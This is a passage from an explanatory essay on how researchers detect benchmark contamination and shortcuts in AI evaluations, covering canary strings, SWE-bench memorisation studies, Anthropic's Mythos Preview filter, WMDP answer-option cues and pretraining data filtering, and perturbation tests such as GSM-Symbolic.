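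A model may remember the string imperfectly, so testers need a rule for near misses. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between people, has a 28-character canary and a two-step check. The first step looks for an exact copy, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. The second slides a window along the model's output and computes

$$1 - \frac{\text{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)}$$

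where $w$ is the text in the window, $t$ is the canary, the bars mean length in characters, and lev is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. An exact copy scores 1, and a copy with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

The same string appears in both AgentFairBench's public files and its private questions, so a match alone does not show which of them was in the training data. The designers reason that if a model's developers never had access to the public files, a match points to the private set. But few developers could prove that they had never collected files posted publicly on the web.

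BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised canaries in 2022, and many later benchmarks reused its string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on whether they have worked. GPT-4 and two older Claude models reproduced the string, as did Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later. According to the post, Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. The post objects that these methods miss benchmarks Google didn't think of, blog posts containing models' worked answers, and experts' discussions of a single question, such as ornithologists arguing about hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filtering is the stronger kind because it looks for the questions themselves, and so catches copies that have lost their canary. The commenter would still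 prefer to use both methods, and there is no obvious reason for Google not to.

Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic had said that it removed documents containing the BIG-bench canary. The filter may have missed a page that quoted the string in a different format. Being able to reproduce the string doesn't prove that a model saw the questions, because people also quote canaries when writing about them. Nor does failing to reproduce it rule out contamination, since the model may have seen every question on a site that left the string out.

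### Asking for a hidden part of the question

Another method needs only the benchmark and access to the model. The tester hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that supplies the exact missing words has probably seen the question before.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether six models could fill in hidden text in 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In one version they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the original text of the hidden one. In the other they hid the longest word in the question itself. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact missing word.

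Reddy M and Karmakar flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions for each model and concluded that the models had memorised most of them. That figure is probably far too high, because a model can guess much of what they hid. The cake-tin question, for example, has the options 1.5, 2, 2.25 and 3. If a tester hides 1.5 and says that 2.25 is correct, a model could easily work out the missing option, since 1.5 is the result of forgetting to square the ratio of the widths. Missing words are often even easier to guess. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance of guessing one at about 0.002%, which would be right for someone picking words at random from a dictionary, but a language model is trained to do this kind of task on text it has never seen.

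Reproducing a wrong option word for word is better evidence, and five of the models did so for 13% to 21% of the questions. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, had no exact matches on either task, yet it partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options, more than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a special form of memory spread across the model. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program misread the model's answers, which would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right in another of their experiments.

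The obvious control is to run the same test on new questions that the models can't have seen, and to count only the difference.

### Withholding what the solver needs

Testers can also keep the question intact but withhold information the model needs to answer it. If the model still succeeds, it must have got the answer some other way. The best-known study of this kind used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Normally, a model gets the report and the project's code, and must change the code to pass tests the model cannot see.

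In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models to name a file that the original programmers had changed to fix a bug. The models were given the project's name and the bug report, but no code or list of files. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76%. To find out how much of this success came from ordinary knowledge, Liang and colleagues collected similar tasks from seven popular Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. They report a top score of 53% on these tasks, although the labels on their chart go up to 56%.

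The researchers ran two more comparisons within the SWE-bench projects, one with older tasks outside the Verified set and one with newer bug reports. They also repeated everything without the reports that mention file paths. In a separate experiment, they deleted whole functions from a file and asked models to rewrite them from little more than the name and the bug report. They then counted how many 5-token sequences in the model's code also appeared in the original code. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap.

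| Source of the tasks | o3 names the right file | The same, without reports that mention paths | Overlap of Opus 4's functions with the real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer reports, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The third row is the most informative. On newer bug reports from these 12 projects, o3's score fell most of the way to its score on outside projects. This suggests that it remembered particular tasks, since knowing the projects well should have helped it about as much on the newer reports.

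But o3 also named the right file for more than half of the outside tasks. Much of the 76% must therefore come from something other than leaked answers, such as knowing how popular projects arrange their files, which an experienced contributor could also use to find the right one. The outside tasks may also have been harder. Liang and colleagues compare file counts for some of their benchmarks but not for the outside projects, which include PyTorch, a very large machine-learning library. Newer reports could also be harder if the projects had reorganised their files since the model's training.

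In a third experiment, models saw only the lines of code just before each change and had to continue them. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues report no comparison with outside projects for this experiment, so it is unclear how many of the passages were short enough to guess.

Anthropic used the same idea to check BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. With web search and other tools, Mythos Preview answered 86.9% of the questions correctly. Anthropic knew that some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data, so it ran the model again without tools or a separate thinking stage. The model scored 24.0%, but in some long responses it worked towards the answer by elimination, using what it already knew. Among responses of up to 5,000 tokens,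 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much of the benchmark the model had memorised.

This is a sensible estimate but not a strict limit. The true figure could be lower, since some of the short correct answers may be lucky guesses or general knowledge. It could also be higher, because a model may have partly memorised an answer that it can't produce unaided but would pick out from a list of search results.

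### Comparing solutions with the official one

When a model has to write a long answer, testers can compare its solution with the official one. They look for matches that the task didn't call for, such as an odd variable name or a comment repeated word for word, and judge whether the model copied from memory. This works less well for short fixes, because two good programmers often write the same one independently.

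OpenAI relied partly on such matches when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The company had used the benchmark to measure how well models do software engineering on their own, an ability it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

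First, many of the hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI looked at 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details the task never specified, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the task didn't mention.

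The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not mention, but the model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, using different approaches to elicit memorized content. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's ID number.

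GPT-5 had the official solutions, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI had a second model check for this and had people review the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks the models recalled, which could be as few as ten or as many as 300.

Memorization helps more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have recalled the fixes, or it may be good at guessing the names a project's programmers would choose.

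OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting it, and a June table in R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model that could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

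### The Mythos Preview filter

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview led its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Anthropic had filtered its training data but still saw signs of memorization on all three benchmarks. In one case, the model devised, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the official fix and wrote out the same helper functions.

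To find out how much of the lead came from memory, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and give a probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorised it. This auditor counted distinctive comments as evidence, along with copied code that could have been written in other ways, but had to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged long comments that matched word for word. Anthropic ran both on every attempt by every model it was comparing, and marked a problem as suspect if any attempt looked memorised.

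Anthropic then dropped every problem above a cutoff and recalculated the scores. Since no one knows the right cutoff, it repeated this across the whole range. A cutoff of 1 keeps all the problems, and lower cutoffs keep only those where no attempt looked very suspicious. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, apart from some erratic results at the lowest cutoffs, where fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic used 0.7 as its reference point because it should catch most memorised solutions, though with some false alarms. That cutoff removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

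Some of Mythos Preview's lead probably came from memory. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and readmitted suspect problems, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, but concludes that memory does not explain the improvement.

A short simulation in *anthropic-error*, by the GitHub user kmdupr33, challenges this conclusion. It uses 500 invented problems, of which the older model solves about 80%. The newer model solves the same ones plus half of the rest, but it has memorised all the extra solutions, so its real advantage is zero, and a perfect filter would show that. Each problem gets a random suspicion score, which is raised for memorised problems, but not always enough to make them stand out.

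An imperfect filter reduces the newer model's lead but does not eliminate it. In these made-up numbers, the newer model leads by about 10 points before any filtering. Anthropic's procedure reduces the average lead to about 4.5 points at a cutoff of 0.7, about 2.7 at 0.5 and just under 1 at 0.3. The lead survives at nearly every cutoff because some memorised solutions always fall below it. A lead that survives filtering is therefore not proof of real skill.

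The objection is correct, but the simulation doesn't look much like Anthropic's results. The simulated lead shrinks by more than half by a cutoff of 0.7 and nearly disappears at the strictest cutoffs, whereas Anthropic reports a large lead across the range. For memory to produce a lead that steady, the auditor would have to be almost unable to detect recalled answers. That could happen if the model remembered the idea behind a fix and wrote its own code, since the auditor looks for copied text. Reworded training examples like those Spiesberger and colleagues studied might have this effect. Varying the cutoff can't rule this out, because every cutoff uses the same auditor.

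The case for real improvement therefore depends mostly on tests the model can't have seen. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview made consistent gains on internal programming benchmarks that don't appear in any training data. This is the right kind of evidence, but the card's discussion of memorisation gives no scores for those benchmarks, so readers have to take the claim on trust.

Outsiders can examine one test, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place on March 21 and 22, after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the written proofs, and Anthropic used the lowest of the three grades. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs. Mathematics differs from programming, and olympiad problems often resemble older ones, but an increase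 of 55 points on new problems makes it easier to believe that the model had also become much better at fixing bugs.

*How good is Mythos?*, an outside comparison using only public scores, estimates that the model was a month or two ahead of the general trend on many good benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. We would expect a larger lead on a test with public solutions if memory helped a little, but also if the model were simply best at programming.

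### What outsiders can see

A developer can search its training data for test answers, delete any it finds and, if it is willing to pay, train a second model without the suspect documents to see what changes. Outsiders can't do any of this with most leading models. They don't know what data the companies collected, licensed or generated, or how often the model saw each document.

Some methods infer whether a text was in the training data from how probable the model finds each successive word. Liang and colleagues had to rule out these methods because commercial models don't give outsiders enough access to those probabilities. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the public web as a substitute for the training data. They flagged a question if the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of their 513 questions, far fewer than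 the 72.5% from their guessing test. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of contamination. A web search finds pages that the developer may never have used, and it misses private data and text that other models wrote for training.

The remaining option is to compare a model's results on two sets of tasks, such as old tasks and new ones, or famous projects and less tested ones. Each comparison assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which outsiders can seldom be sure of.

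Openness also has a disadvantage for developers. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could not have found the same mistake in a closed model, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo is unusually contaminated.

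Private questions avoid some of these problems, but an outside tester normally has to send them to the company that runs the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe an alternative that Google tried in August with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment, where Google can't read the questions and the testers can't copy the model. This stops the questions from leaking into the next model's training data. But the testers still don't know what the current model was trained on, so they can't rule out that its training data included very similar questions.

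## Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests and models trained without the knowledge

A multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows even if none of its questions were in the training data, because the answer options may give the answers away. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a good benchmark for seeing how much this matters, because researchers have tested models on its answer options alone and have trained models from scratch without the kind of text its questions draw on.

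### What WMDP asks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced several thousand four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The public biology set that later studies use has 1,273 questions.

The questions test dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public list of the most hazardous facts would help attackers. They cover material close to those facts, such as earlier research that the dangerous work builds on, or one component of a larger task. Experts removed any questions they considered sensitive, and two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question.

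This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues then used to check the public stand-ins. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. That is encouraging, but both sets came from the same writing process and share a format, so any shortcuts in one are probably in the other too.

WMDP was also meant to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses certain knowledge. The team's method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on the general benchmark MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

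Li and colleagues, like Righetti, trusted low scores more than high ones, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into a working plan. They also conceded that memorised facts may be over-represented in the biology questions, many of which came from open-access papers that models had probably trained on.

Developers went on to use WMDP as a safety test, and by June 2025 it and the Virology Capabilities Test were among the three most common benchmarks in their biological risk evaluations, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, and found the benchmark largely saturated. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes WMDP as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall", which seems about right. The *Code World Model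 Preparedness Report* (May 2026) still used it to compare four open models, which scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions. GPT-4 had already scored 81.6% on an early version in 2024.

### Answering without the question

In a choice-only test, a model sees the answer options but not the question. If it does much better than guessing, something in the options must be helping it.

The shortcut can be trivial or quite sophisticated. Given only the options from the cake-tin question, a model might pick 2.25 because it has two decimal places. Or it might use the fact that 2.25 is the square of 1.5, another option, to infer that the question is probably about scaling up an area, and pick 2.25 on that basis. Both methods give the correct answer, but the second requires some of the mathematics the question was supposed to test.

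Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, using any cues it could find, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options per question, where guessing would score 10%. A language model had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to spot. Before this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so just asking a model to answer without the question can miss many of the available cues. However, a model that could use such cues doesn't necessarily rely on them when it can read the question.

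Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how models choose answers when they see only the options. They tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks, and all of them did better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while choosing answers on ARC. Some explanations relied on shallow cues. In one, the model picked 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. Their reconstructions matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

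These explanations may not show how the models chose, although they passed several consistency checks. Balepur and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some questions had leaked. Still, their results suggest that not every choice-only success is a flaw in the test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty questions, has a stricter rule. Three models answer from the options alone and also guess what the question was. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if they choose correctly but guess the question wrong.

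Test writers can remove some cues by making the options more alike. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. A model chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the answer from the options.

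### The robust subset

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed a version of WMDP on which a good score would require knowledge of biology. The public questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When the team gave three open models the answer options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%.

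Contamination could also produce scores like these, because a model trained on WMDP might recognise a set of options and remember the answer. The team included Llama 3.3 for this reason, since its reported training cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. They removed a question only if all three models answered it correctly, so contamination of the other two models could not by itself cause a question to be removed.

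The three models agreed on 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 179. The remaining 868 questions make up the robust subset.

The split is useful but rough. Because of its cutoff, Llama 3.3 was not trained on the benchmark, but it may well have been trained on the papers the questions came from, and a model that knows the subject can sometimes pick the one true statement out of four. So some of the 405 questions are probably reasonable, and the team did not check whether the models had inferred what was being asked.

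The robust subset still contains shortcuts. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 answered about a third of its 868 questions correctly from the options alone, and a model trained to find cues might do better. Chandak and colleagues give an example from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Models shown only the options did worse on a corrected subset made by other researchers than on the original test, but a model trained on the options scored 93% on the corrected subset and 87% on the original.

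O'Brien and colleagues also tested six other open models of four to eight billion parameters. Each scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on the robust subset than on the full set. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 72.4% overall, 89.1% on the shortcut questions and 64.6% on the robust ones. Shortcuts may not explain all of that drop, because the shortcut questions may also have been the easiest for anyone who knew some biology.

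### Training a model without the facts

The most direct way to test whether a score depends on particular documents is to train another model without them. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter flagged documents that used several technical terms typical of a set of papers, including those on which WMDP's questions were based. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, 8.42% of the total in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only 4.96% of the total. In a check on labelled documents, the list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half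 of the documents it caught were irrelevant, so filtering also removed a good deal of harmless material.

The team also tested the models without showing them the options. A program calculates the probability the model gives each answer as a reply to the question, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one. The model cannot compare the options, so the team removed questions that depend on them (such as those with "all of the above"), which left 1,076. The last column below is an average over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

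| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports values for some of these figures that differ by up to 0.7 points, so the small differences between the two filters on the robust questions mean little. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage.

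On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 above, so about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing depended on the deleted text. When the options were hidden, the filtered models fell to about the level of guessing. This suggests that most of their remaining margin on the robust questions came from comparing the options.

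Scores on the shortcut questions fell by 17 to 24 points, much more than on the robust questions. This is the more surprising result, because deleting biology papers should have made little difference if models answered these questions purely from surface cues. Knowledge must have helped here too, perhaps by letting the model recognise a true statement, as in the explanations that Balepur and colleagues read. The filtered models still scored around 50% on the shortcut questions, so a model can get many of them right without the deleted material.

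A rise in score may not reflect new knowledge, as a failed experiment in the same paper suggests. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with false information, expecting that training on the result would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. Instead, the training often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing, even when wrong, helped the models exploit cues in the questions.

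To check whether the filter had simply removed practice at multiple choice, they also trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples that excluded sensitive biology. Both improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

### Supplying the missing information

If the filtered models did badly because they lacked facts, giving them the facts should help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the sensitive collection. Models answered them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when they had the abstract.

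So filtering had not damaged the models' ability to read about the subject and use what they read. Together with the stable scores on general tests, this is good evidence that they did worse on WMDP because they lacked stored facts. It is much weaker evidence about their reasoning, because the team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. Finding the right sentence and matching it to an option would often have been enough.

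This result also makes a low score less reassuring. A filtered model with web search could find much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. That may be true of simple facts, but it is less convincing for a novice who can find a technical paper but not understand it. Their test cannot show whether the model would help such a novice, because a novice could answer its questions from the abstract.

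### Whether a larger model could fill the gaps

We cannot tell from the experiment whether a leading model would work out the missing facts. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the robust questions, and none of the models wrote out reasoning before answering. A model this weak might fail to work out a fact that a much stronger one could, using the general biology still in its training data.

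Questions differ in how much of the answer a solver can derive. A solver can work out the answer to the cake-tin question, but not a name like "appeal to ignorance". WMDP contains many questions about what researchers observed in particular experiments, and even an excellent scientist might have to look up the answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not sort the questions by whether a solver could deduce the answer, so their scores combine both kinds.

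The best evidence on how model size changes the effect of filtering comes from medicine, a harmless subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted medical articles, then calculated the least compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. For the largest model, deleting whole documents multiplied the compute needed to reach a given level by about 30, and deleting individual medical words and phrases multiplied it by more than 7,000. Both effects grew with model size. The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

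The gap grew with model size, whereas one would expect it to shrink if larger models were getting better at reconstructing medicine from everything else they had read. But the largest of these models was only about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting the next word of an article is also very different from working on a problem for an hour, as current models can.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether results from language models carry over to models trained directly on DNA or proteins. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in such models even after developers filter the training data.

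## Changing the problem or the reasoning to see if the answer follows

O'Brien and colleagues changed a model's training data and kept the questions the same. It is much cheaper to keep the same model and change the questions, which researchers call perturbation. A tester changes a detail that a memorized answer depends on, tries to keep the problem equally hard, and compares the scores before and after.

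Changing the widths of the cake tins tested whether the model had recalled the answer to a single question. When every question in a benchmark is altered in this way, the fall in the score is an estimate of how much memory contributed to the original score. This holds only if the altered questions are no harder than the originals, which is difficult to ensure.

### Altered rules and altered numbers

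*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changes the conditions that people normally take for granted in a task. For example, people normally add in base 10, where 35 + 26 = 61. In base 9, where a column carries over at nine, 35 + 26 = 62. The procedure is the same, but most of the sums a model has read are in base 10.

The team built 11 tasks like this. One used a made-up version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and another used chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the team also asked a simpler question about each new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still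 did worse on the tasks.

But the models mostly beat guessing, and those that did better under the normal rules tended to do better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. Their arithmetic results do suggest that familiarity mattered. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and which are probably more common in training data, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10.

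The team also admits that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In another task, models had to name a note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which takes two steps instead of one. People might do worse under the altered rules too, at least if they were rushed. The comparison can also understate how much a model relies on memory, because some of the altered versions exist online and the model may have learned them.

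Changing only the details of a question avoids some of these problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the same style and at the same level as the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and kept it private. Bean and colleagues were thinking of new problems of this kind when they suspected that contamination had raised scores on GSM8K.

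In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The harder version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which changes the answer to $18.

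The last set of altered problems adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
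|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The evidence for this is uneven. Changing the names and numbers comes closest here to testing for memorised answers, and it lowered the four models' scores by between 0.1 and 4.3 points. The original score rests on only 100 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score 85% or 95% by chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

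The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, by too much for luck to explain. But they also make the question harder to interpret. Writers of school problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a reader looks for a use for it. In one item, a shopper buys school supplies and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview wrongly subtracted the 10%. This mistake is worrying in a model that people rely on, but it isn't a sign that the model had memorised the original problem.

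### A rewritten chart test

Models from 2026 can do well even on rewritten versions of questions they had the chance to memorise. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated whether contamination had raised scores on CharXiv, the benchmark about scientific charts. Mythos Preview had scored 86.1% without tools, against 61.5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had filtered the chart images out of its training data, but a text search showed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were still there.

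Anthropic then rewrote 100 items by hand, altering the question or the chart so that the right answer changed. A new question might ask for a different label, or for the second-lowest line on a graph instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorization had contributed little to the scores.

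This is a good reason not to infer an inflated score from contamination alone. A search of the training data can show that a model had the chance to memorise an answer, but not that it did so or needed to. The pair may have appeared only once, without its chart, and a model that can read the chart would have answered correctly anyway.

All three models scored higher on the rewritten questions, which is a little odd. Memory of the answers could only have helped on the originals, so if the two sets were equally hard, scores on the rewritten set should have been the same or lower. The rise suggests either luck or slightly easier questions, and easier questions could hide an effect of memory. If the new questions were five points easier and memory added three points on the old ones, scores would still be two points higher on the new set. A score near 86% on 100 questions also has a margin of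 error of about seven points either way. Memory may therefore have helped a bit, though probably not enough to explain a lead of almost 25 points over Opus 4.6.

Rewriting questions also can't detect every effect of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training a model on reworded copies of half a benchmark raised its scores on the other half just as much. A model trained this way on CharXiv questions would do well on new CharXiv questions too.

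If a developer finds questions from a dangerous-capability evaluation in its training data, it would make sense to rewrite some of them and retest the model before discounting a high score. Testers have altered reverse-engineering tasks in computer security to check for recall in this way. Rewriting isn't always possible, as Anthropic found with MMMU-Pro.

### Making the problem bigger until the model fails

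A benchmark with one altered version per question gives two scores to compare. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) instead tests models on larger and larger problems that use the same rule, to find the size at which they stop succeeding.

Their program puts people in a line and describes it one pair of neighbours at a time, in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It shuffles the sentences and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The lines double in length from 4 people up to 1,024. The program generates a new line for each puzzle, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the puzzle before. Each puzzle also has a second version with the same answer, in which some sentences are turned round, as in "Bob is behind Amy", and the sentences come in a different order.

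Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it gets both versions right. They call the share of puzzles with both versions right $R$, the share with both wrong $D$, and the share with only one right $U$, so that

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \frac{U}{2}$$

GPT-4.1's mean accuracy fell from 98.3% with 4 people to 73.1% with 1,024, and $R$ fell from 97.0% to 56.8%. An ordinary accuracy score would not show that success on about a third of the 1,024-person puzzles depended on which version the model was given ($U$ was 32.7%).

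Some failures had little to do with length. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on the first version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was right only half the time. Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, did better with left and right than with front and behind. The models did even worse with invented words for directions. Even when the prompt explained how these words related to each other, the models' answers to the two versions agreed hardly more often than chance.

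Unfamiliar wording can sharply lower a model's score even when the model applies the same rule fairly well in ordinary English. Nearly all perturbation tests make the wording less familiar in some way, so a low score on the altered version might mean that the model had memorised the original, or only that the new wording made the problem harder for it.

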